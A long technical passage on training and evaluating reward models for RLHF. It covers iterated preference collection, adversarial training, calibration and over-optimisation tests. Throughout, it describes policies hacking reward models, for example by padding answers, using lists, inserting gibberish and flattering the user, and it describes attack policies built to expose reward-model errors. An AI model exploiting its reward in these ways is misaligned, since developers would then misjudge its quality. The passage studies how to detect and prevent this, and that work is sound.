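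The new pairs can't always replace the old ones, though. Suppose quality depends only on length and peaks at 200 words. The starting policy writes 50 to 150 words, so annotators prefer the longer answer in every pair, and the reward model learns that longer is better. The policy then drifts to writing 300 to 500 words, where annotators always prefer the shorter answer. A reward model trained only on the new pairs learns that shorter is better and would push the next policy towards one-word answers. If it trains on both sets, it can learn that the best length is between 150 and 300 words.

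Developers widely assume that preference pairs should come from a recent version of the model they are training. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that this need is not well documented, although Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Vendors typically deliver pairs in weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers often discard much of the early data. By 2026, no developer had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

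### Anthropic's weekly rounds

The most detailed early account of the loop is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers worried about how their reward models handled very good answers. When they tested only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Even a calibrated model could show this drop, because two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be right only 60% of the time when two scores differ by 0.4. But the crowdworkers' choices between versions of the policy also didn't match what the scores predicted.

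"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes a test for when a policy starts to exploit its reward model. The researchers split the preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first while scoring its answers with the second. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave the policy higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every member of their ensembles.

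Anthropic responded by collecting comparisons of better answers. In the last phase, which lasted about five weeks, the researchers updated the policies roughly weekly. Each time, they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models from scratch. They also kept several versions of the policy in use at once, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied. The table gives the number of helpfulness comparisons from each source and the final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs.

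| Source of the answers | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N, usually with 16 answers | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies after reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

Accuracy is lowest on the newest answers, even though the reward model had trained on similar ones, evidently because better answers are harder to tell apart.

Crowdworkers preferred the policies from the weekly rounds, but those policies were trained with about 20% more preference data and better settings. The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison, with identical settings and equal amounts of data. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters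 as well as their number. However, the group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the researchers think its quality probably improved, so the later labels may also have been cleaner.

New rounds of comparisons improve the reward model only on the kinds of responses annotators are asked to compare. Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. In the harmlessness data, annotators had picked the more harmful answer at each turn, so the reward model saw few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The weekly rounds could not fill this gap because they collected no harmlessness comparisons. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

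### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the loop in a simulation small enough to repeat many times. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human annotators and also measured the policy's true quality.

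In each of the four rounds, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, using answers from the latest policy. They trained a new reward model for five passes over its data, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They compared three ways of choosing the reward model's data, restarting the policy from its original checkpoint in every round, and ran most configurations with eight random seeds. The update counts in the table are calculated from the batch size of 32.

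| Data for the reward model | Pairs in round 4 | Updates in round 4 | True score in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | 156 | Much better than round 1 |
| Equal sample from every round | 1,000 | 156 | Slightly better than newest only |
| All rounds together | 4,000 | 625 | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

In the first round, the policy's true score fell steeply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and turned negative, though zero is an arbitrary point on this scale. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive at that divergence with all three methods. Best-of-N with 244 answers moves a policy less than 5 nats, so these results concern very long reinforcement learning runs.

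Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the trained and gold reward models, because averages can hide large errors on a few answers. At high KL divergence, the two distributions moved apart again in every round.

Retraining the reward model did not fix a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous policy's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but worse results than a full restart.

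The researchers also tried to carry over earlier rounds by combining the reward models instead of the data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models was no better overall than using the newest one. With 160 million, ensembles had by the fourth round come close to matching pooling all the data, but they require running every reward model during policy training.

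### More pairs or newer pairs

Every reward model in this study started from the same checkpoint with a new scoring layer, so the study compares data sets and does not test sequential fine-tuning. Its results therefore don't establish that a reward model should keep learning from round to round. The model trained only on the newest pairs never saw the older pairs, so it could not have forgotten them. Pooling all the rounds is mixed training, even though the data arrived in stages.

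The advantage of pooling may also come entirely from having four times as many pairs and updates. When the number of pairs was equal, adding old pairs to the new ones made little difference. The study has no run with 4,000 pairs from the first policy, so it doesn't show whether a developer who can collect 4,000 labels should collect them all on the first policy or spread them over four rounds.

A cleaner comparison is between the first round and the fourth round with only the newest data. Both reward models had 1,000 pairs, the same starting checkpoint and the same number of updates, and both policies started from the same place. The main difference was which policy wrote the answers, and the collapse beyond 200 nats disappeared in the fourth round. This supports Anthropic's finding that newer answers are more useful than the same number of old ones. However, the newest-only runs had four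 seeds instead of eight. The simulated annotator's preferences also stayed fixed, while people's may change over months of collection.

Training on only the newest pairs also did much less harm than in the invented length example. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so new pairs probably still test most of what the old ones did. Four rounds may also be too few for the loss of older data to matter.

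### Continuing from the previous reward model

A developer can instead start each round from the previous reward model and train it only on the new pairs. Over eight equal rounds, this takes 8 rounds' worth of computation, compared with 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 for retraining from scratch on everything each time. The developer also doesn't need to keep the old pairs.

The main risk is that the reward model forgets earlier corrections. Suppose a first policy exploits a reward model by padding its answers, and new labels correct the error. Later policies no longer pad, so later pairs contain no padding. The reward model may gradually lose the correction, and a policy could then go back to padding. The risk is greater if the policy restarts from its original checkpoint each round, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, because it then produces the early kinds of answers again. Replay and the other remedies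 for forgetting apply here. *HPSv3++* (2026), which continues training an image reward model on pictures from newer generators, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with what the model learned before.

A reward model trained alongside one policy may also work poorly for another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier evidence that reward functions learned this way can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's repaired reward functions mostly succeeded at this, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the repair process had used.

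The largest experiment with continuous updating comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on up to 200,000 prompts, with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulating the human choices. They compared four procedures:

- The offline version collects every label on answers from the original policy and trains one reward model.
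- The periodic version collects new answers every 25,600 labels and retrains the reward model and the policy from their original checkpoints on all the data so far.
- The online version updates the existing reward model and policy after every 64 labels.
- The exploration version does the same, but asks for labels on the pairs about which a set of 100 small scoring networks disagrees most.

All three alternatives clearly beat the offline version, and the exploration version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline version's results with 200,000. So a reward model can go through thousands of consecutive updates without replaying old pairs and still train a good policy.

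The experiment doesn't show that continuing to train a reward model is better than restarting it, because the online version differed from the periodic one in other ways. It got fresh answers 400 times as often, chose the policy's training answers differently, and added a small positive constant to every training signal, without which the policy eventually collapsed. The prompts arrived in random order from one fixed set, so only the answers drifted, and forgetting was less of a risk than if the subject matter had changed. A direct test would give two reward models the same stream of pairs and restart only one of them.

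### Updating the reward model without new human labels

Human labels are too slow to collect at every training step, so some methods get labels elsewhere. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the reward model judges maths answers against a reference solution and trains on new pairs of answers at every policy step. The chosen answer in each pair is written by the policy and accepted by a rule-based checker. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers this checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. Another language model creates the rejected answer by rewriting the chosen one to reach a wrong result.

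The labels are therefore reliable, but the two answers in a pair come from different models. The reward model could learn to recognise the second model's writing instead of checking the maths. Askell and colleagues' pairs of human and machine-written comments have the same weakness. Hong and colleagues report that updating prevented reward hacking and raised average accuracy by 0.54% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The accuracy gain is small for a procedure that adds a training step and a second language model.

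Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use no outside labels. Their reward model also learns to predict the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. It treats answers above that average as good and those below it as bad, then trains to push the two groups further apart. Early in training it uses only answers far from the average, and later it includes closer ones, which makes this an easy-to-hard curriculum.

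The labels repeat the reward model's own errors. If the model overrates padding, a padded answer scores well above average, is labelled good, and gets an even higher score after the update. The curriculum starts with confident judgements like this one. The method still raised the average over six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3, and a policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.7% to 54.2%. It may sharpen distinctions that the reward model mostly gets right, but it has no obvious way to correct an error that the policy exploits.

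*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO. It reports that the policy's true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, though this doesn't rule out a later decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

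### Adding adversarial examples in later rounds

Instead of waiting for the policy to find errors, a developer can train a second policy to look for them. The best-controlled recent study of later rounds does this. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, gave the attacking policy a reward based on two reward models, the target r₁ and a second one r₂:

attack reward = r₁ − λ r₂, if r₁ is above the starting policy's average score for the prompt

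The attacker gets a much lower reward if r₁ is below that average. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 and 1 gets −7. The large λ steers the attacker towards answers that the second model scores as bad, and away from good answers that the two models differ on only in how high they score them. With equal weights, the attacker's success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

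The attacks exposed errors in leading reward models. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack's answer was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked.

For adversarial training, Bukharin and colleagues pair each attacking answer with an ordinary answer from the starting policy and label the attacking answer as rejected. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and further rounds brought little gain.

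Policies trained against the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary reward models. In the simulated setting, with three random seeds, the best true score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score declined less after its peak. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, which barely reflected the difference under reinforcement learning.

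The study also compared this method with ensembles and with a method that adds two to five times as many ordinary pairs, made by borrowing answers from other prompts. The borrowed pairs helped a lot, but training was still less stable than with the adversarial ones, so extra data alone doesn't explain the result. One weakness of the simulated test is its gold reward model, Nvidia's two-stage model from HelpSteer2-Preference, which did worse than guessing on RM-Bench's hard questions and is the one that gave gibberish high scores. Two language-model judges also favoured adversarial training in the tests on real preference data.

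Two rounds took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training of the reward model and policy. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, probably because the pairs were too similar. This hints that a second round helps in a way a larger first round would not, though no experiment compared the two directly. Each reward model restarts from scratch on shuffled data, so the benefit comes from which pairs the later rounds find, not from the order in which the model trains on them.

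A developer can also respond to new exploits without retraining the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model searches the policy's recent answers for signs of reward hacking, especially the answers that training is reinforcing. It writes a rule against each pattern it finds. A judge checks every new answer against the rules, and violations lower the reward. Leaving the reward model unchanged avoids forgetting, but the system drops rules that the policy no longer breaks, so the language model has to detect a pattern again if it returns.

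## Testing what a schedule did to shortcuts, calibration and resistance to exploitation

Few published comparisons isolate the order of the data, so a developer who wants to know what a schedule did will usually have to run their own comparison. A benchmark score won't be enough, because it doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts, calibration or resistance to exploitation by a policy.

### Versions of one training run

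Every version of the run needs the same preference pairs, base model and number of updates, and should get the same number of tuning attempts. Four versions cover the main questions.

| Version | Training data | What a comparison with the planned order tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planned order | All stages in sequence | – |
| Mixed | The same pairs in random order | Whether the schedule helps at all |
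| Reversed | The same stages, backwards | Whether the direction matters |
| Last stage only | Pairs from the final stage, repeated to fill the run | Whether the earlier stages contribute anything |

The reversed run changes which stage comes last as well as the direction, so the last stage alone may explain a difference, as in the Curriculum-RLAIF experiments. A fifth version that keeps the final stage in place and shuffles everything before it would help separate the two effects. If this version does as well as the planned order, the gradual progression contributes nothing.

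Some schedules also drop pairs or stop early, so they need an additional control: a run on exactly the same pairs in shuffled order. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, training on such subsets in shuffled order beat training on the full data in shuffled order, so part of the curriculum's apparent benefit came from leaving out difficult text.

Repeating the last stage to fill the run may not be a fair substitute for more data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that four passes over a set of comparisons gave a reward model no better than one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. But when Malik and colleagues picked their best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, eight of the 18 had made two passes. It is safest to run the last stage both once and repeatedly, and to compare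 the planned order with the better result.

Each version also needs to be trained with several seeds, since the seed changes the initial scoring layer and the order of pairs within a stage. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five seeds for each version, the difference in mean accuracy between two versions has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/5), or 0.95 points. Seed variation alone could easily produce a one-point gap, but a three-point gap is fairly convincing evidence that the versions differ.

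Noise can easily look like an effect of the schedule. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) describes a small experiment that compared the traditional order of the 64 figures in the I Ching with four other ways of ordering training data for a language model. In one network, the easy-to-hard order gave the lowest loss of the five under a decaying learning rate and the highest under a constant one. This reversal could be noise, because the five results were within 0.04 bits per byte of each other in both cases, and the noise over three seeds was 0.06.

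### Separating order from learning-rate decay

When the learning rate decays, pairs seen later in training get smaller steps, so a comparison of schedules mixes the effect of order with the effect of step size. Repeating every version at a constant learning rate removes this problem.

The learning-rate schedule can greatly change how much the order of training examples matters. Conklin et al. (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on ten arrangements of one set of conflicting examples. The spread between arrangements was 2.2 times the noise level under a cosine decay and 11.6 times at a constant rate. They interpret decay as a form of averaging that blends the effects of examples from different points in the run. If they are right, some papers that found an effect of order and some that found none may differ mainly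 in their learning-rate schedules.

A constant learning rate makes the effect of order easier to see, but it often isn't the best way to train, and the best decay depends on the data schedule. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, when mathematical text entered gradually, the best final decay took up about half as large a share of the period with that text as when it entered all at once. Using the same decay for every version can therefore favour the version it suits best. After the constant-rate comparison, the developer should tune the decay separately for each version and compare the best results.

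If the planned order does better only at a constant learning rate, order has a real effect that decay removes. If it does better only under decay, the advantage probably comes from which pairs were trained on while the learning rate was high. Giving those pairs more weight in mixed training might then work just as well.

Five versions, five seeds and two learning-rate schedules make 50 runs. This is practical for reward models with a few billion parameters, but much less so if each run includes training a policy. Bukharin and colleagues needed 224 GPU hours to train one reward model and its policy, so 50 such runs would take about 11,000 GPU hours. A developer can instead measure shortcuts and calibration in all 50 reward models and train policies against only a few.

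### Measuring shortcuts

The simplest test splits the held-out pairs by whether the better answer is also the longer one. Suppose the better answer is longer in 70% of pairs. A reward model that is right on 88% of those pairs and 48% of the others has an overall accuracy of 76%, the same as a model that is right on 79% and 69%. But the first model does worse than guessing when the better answer is shorter, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. The same split works for lists, headings and bold text, and some benchmarks, such as RM-Bench, have it built in.

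Running a trivial model on the same pairs also helps. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) included a baseline that picks the longer answer. When one coding answer was right and the other wrong, this baseline picked the right one only 31% of the time, so the correct programs were mostly the shorter ones. A 340-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia did so 49% of the time. Pairs like these are useful for testing whether a reward model favors longer answers.

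Splitting the pairs does not show what causes a preference, though. Longer answers often contain more examples or caveats, and the reward model may be responding to those. A cleaner test is to edit one feature of an answer, leave the rest unchanged and compare the scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other because both should contain any general traces of rewriting. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork preference data, and three language models acting as judges. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

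The reward models preferred the answer in list form 89.5% of the time and the padded answer 60.1% of the time. People also liked the lists, so a strong preference is not necessarily an error. The models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs and more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, with an average of 39.4%. The paper calls this disagreement "miscalibration", but it measures which answer a model prefers, not how confident the model is.

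The training data explain part of the problem. In a sample of the Skywork pairs where only one answer was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models evidently turned modest imbalances in the labels into much stronger preferences. A training schedule could increase or reduce this amplification, and testing on edited pairs would show the change.

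Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried an extra training stage. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs and some ordinary chatbot comparisons. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. The improvement was largest for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points).

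Disagreement rose, however, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The paper attributes this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did. With 100 pairs per feature, changes this small could also be noise. The experiment is a useful template for testing a late stage, but no run included the edited pairs from the start, so it doesn't show that adding them at the end is better.

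Regression is another option, and it expresses the size of a bias in practical units. The developer takes held-out pairs of known quality and fits the margin between the two answers to their differences:

m = b_Q × difference in quality + b_L × difference in length + b_F × difference in formatting

Suppose b_Q is 1.2 for a right answer against a wrong one, and b_L is 0.4 per hundred extra words. Then 300 words of padding cancel the advantage of being right. The ratio b_Q/b_L is the real-data equivalent of the last column in the earlier table for two pairs and two orders. It stays the same if a schedule doubles every margin, so it allows a fair comparison between schedules. The phi coefficient from the WorldPM experiments also measures reliance on length but does not hold quality fixed.

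Regression can only control for the kinds of quality that someone has labelled, so a large length coefficient needs to be confirmed with edited pairs. All of these tests require the developer to suspect a feature in advance. Exhaustive token search and reading the answers selected by best-of-256 sampling can reveal unexpected features.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

A reliability curve compares confidence with accuracy. The developer groups held-out pairs by the confidence their margins imply, from 50% to 100%, and plots how often the reward model is right in each group. If it is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

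ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in group b and n is the total. *RewardUQ* (2026) presents a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. It instead counts every pair in both directions, which gives the same result if the groups are symmetrical. A common mistake would be to use only the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, because the chosen answer wins by definition and the accuracy would be 100% in every group.

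Suppose a reward model is right on 75% of the pairs with a margin of 2. That margin implies 88% confidence, so the model is overconfident. The margin that implies 75% is log(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10. Dividing all margins by 2 / 1.10 = 1.82 corrects the error without changing any ranking. On real data, the developer picks the divisor with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs. Even after this correction, a single score can't be read as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that uses such as safety gating, where a system blocks answers that score below a threshold, need another calibration step.

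A single divisor works only if the error is the same everywhere. Suppose the 75% is the average of 95% on maths questions and 55% on open-ended chat, with equal numbers of each. After division, the model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 20 points underconfident on maths and 20 points overconfident on chat. The right divisors would have been 0.68 for maths and about 10 for chat. A schedule that ends on one domain could easily produce this error, because the last stage may change margins most in the domain it covers.

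Calibration therefore needs testing separately in each domain, and even that may be too coarse. *InfAlign* (2024) tests a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using 100 answers to each of ten prompts. It defines calibration differently, as agreement between an answer's score and its rank among the 100 answers to the same prompt. Score and rank clearly disagreed on most prompts, by amounts that varied from prompt to prompt.

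The quality of the labels in the last stage can also change the scale of the margins. If a share ε of the labels on similar pairs is wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of

m = log((1 − ε) / ε)

The reward margin that minimizes the training loss is 1.10 when 25% of the labels are wrong and 2.94 when 5% are. With clean labels, margins keep widening until the run ends or label smoothing limits them. A last stage of carefully checked pairs can therefore widen margins in general, including on close calls where people disagree, while a last stage of noisy votes should shrink them. The developer can track this by finding, after every stage, the divisor that best calibrates the margins on the same held-out pairs. If the divisor rises, confidence has grown more than accuracy justifies.

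Recent studies of reward model calibration don't vary the training schedule. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration error in existing reward models on RewardBench 2. The best-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so neither measure can replace the other. *RewardUQ* compares several ways of estimating uncertainty, such as ensembles of small scoring networks on top of one language model. It finds that model size and the starting model matter most, and recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. This result is the closest to a test of staged training, but the earlier tuning also added preference data, so it can't separate the effect of order from that of the extra data.

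RewardBench 2 includes 102 "ties" questions that each have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong must exceed the spread among the right answers. Dividing all of a model's scores by the same positive number doesn't change whether it meets these conditions. If the spread among right answers is large, a policy trained on those scores could learn to give the same answer every time, with no gain in quality. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model leads the benchmark overall but scores 81.2 on ties. A 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained is eight points behind it overall but scores 88.3 on ties.

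### What the scale does to a policy

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. If one schedule produces wider score margins than another, a developer could mistake the effect of a weaker relative penalty for a difference in the reward model's preferences.

PPO has a further problem with large scores. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the resulting errors lead to overly aggressive changes to the policy. In their tests on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, capping the reward reduced reward hacking, and so did raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. They recommend replacing the raw score r with

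σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt. The new reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. It can never exceed 1, and it levels off as the reward model becomes confident. The resulting policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was at least five points higher than with the other methods they tried. One of those methods rescaled the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, which did not prevent reward hacking, so controlling the scale alone is not enough.

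Calibration still matters when the policy's reward is the sigmoid of its margin over the reference. Suppose a reward model assigns a margin of 4 where the calibrated margin would be 2.2. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.018 at 4 and 0.090 at 2.2, so the policy gets only a fifth as much extra reward for a small further improvement. Two reward models that rank all answers identically could therefore produce different policies. To separate the effect of scale from that of ranking, the developer can divide each reward model's scores by its own fitted divisor before training the policy. At least one comparison should use the raw scores, because many developers would use the finished reward model without rescaling its scores.

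### The gold-model test

The gold-model test that Wolf and colleagues used, with a large reward model standing in for people, comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a gold model with 6 billion. They then optimised a policy against each reward model and tracked the gold model's score for the policy's answers.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The gold score R then follows one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

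best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the initial benefit of optimisation, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak gold score. For best-of-N, the peak is α² / (4β), at d = α / (2β). For reinforcement learning, it is βd, at d = e^(α/β − 1).

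As an illustration, let α = 1 and suppose that one schedule gives β = 0.20 and another gives β = 0.15. With best-of-N, the true reward is d(1 − βd). For β = 0.20 it peaks at 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats. For β = 0.15 it peaks at 1.67, at 11.1 nats. The usual estimate of the divergence for best-of-N is

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

so these peaks correspond to about 1,400 and 180,000 answers per prompt. The estimate is too high for a policy that often repeats itself, since choosing among identical answers changes nothing.

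| Answers per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | True reward, β = 0.20 | True reward, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 1.66 |

With four answers, the better schedule leads by only 5%. With 64 it leads by 14%, and with 60,000 by 43%. A test with a small N can therefore miss a large difference in robustness. One large pool of answers per prompt is enough to estimate the whole curve, so there is no need to sample separately for each N.

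The comparison should use one optimisation method throughout, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Wolf and colleagues grouped their results by KL divergence and averaged over seeds, which also works for comparing schedules. For DPO curricula, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula relating gold score to KL divergence in reinforcement learning also fits well when GPT-4 win rates replace gold scores.

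Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If this were generally true, a schedule could only improve robustness by lowering the validation loss, and testing policies would be unnecessary. Exceptions are likely, since reward models of nearly equal accuracy differed greatly under search in the ensemble and adversarial-training experiments.

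The standard setup may also understate the benefit of a curriculum. The gold model always marks whichever answer it scores higher as chosen, so the training data contain no random errors, and curricula have tended to help most when labels are noisy. To test an easy-to-hard schedule fairly, the developer can sample each label with the probability implied by the gold model's score margin. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried this and got noisier results, so the test will need more seeds. The gold model should also differ from the reward models under test in both base model and training data, or it may share their errors.

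A gold model isn't needed when answers can be checked. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and measured how often the reward model's top choice was correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. If accuracy at 32 is below its peak, the reward model has been over-optimised. This happened to many reward models on coding problems. The test takes little enough compute to run on every seed, but choosing the best of 32 answers corresponds to only 2.5 nats of KL divergence, so it can't detect errors that appear under a stronger search.

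### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome

Choosing a schedule by its benchmark score would take much less work than these tests, and there is some justification for doing so for best-of-N. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues found that its scores predicted best-of-16 results well, and that the factuality questions were the most predictive. But the reward models they tested varied widely in quality. Versions of one training run will usually score within a few points of each other, so the benchmark will rank them less reliably.

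Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning less well. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the gain in true reward from policy training. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts was a better predictor. For reward models that write critiques, *R-Align* (2026) reports that benchmark scores correlate with policy performance at 0.38 for RewardBench 2, 0.37 for HelpSteer3 and 0.22 for the human preference data from Frick and colleagues. A stricter score that also counts the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences. Its rank correlations are only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, although both are higher than those of the two earlier benchmarks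 it was compared with.

The most realistic of these tests used votes from real users. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a copy of the model on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original model. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the votes, and a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.95. The finding is still plausible, because a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any category.

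A comparison of schedules should report the score for the weakest category as well as the average, and include test pairs from the policy's training prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the finished model. The schedule is part of that recipe, so developers need to retest it whenever the base model or the data changes.

### Warning signs

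The causes in this table are the likeliest ones, and the last column gives a way to check each.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The planned order beats the reversed order but not mixed training | The reversed run ends on unsuitable pairs | Keep the last stage fixed and shuffle the rest |
| The advantage disappears at a constant learning rate | The schedule gave useful pairs larger steps | Give those pairs more weight in mixed training |
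| Training on the last stage alone does just as well | The earlier stages taught little, or the model forgot them | Test on pairs from each stage after every stage |
| Overall accuracy is steady, but accuracy falls when the better answer is shorter | Length predicted the labels in an early or final stage | Balance length within that stage and retrain |
| Margins widen while accuracy stays the same | Very clean labels or too many passes in the last stage | Refit the divisor after every stage |
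| Calibration is good overall but poor within domains | The last stage covered only some domains | Draw a reliability curve for each domain |
| Best-of-N works well, but PPO fails | Large scores, or a mismatch with the policy's lineage or prompts | Rescale the scores, then try a reward model built from the policy's checkpoint |
| Benchmark accuracy rises, but the gold score peaks earlier | Rare, large errors that ordinary pairs do not contain | Read the winning answers at a large N |
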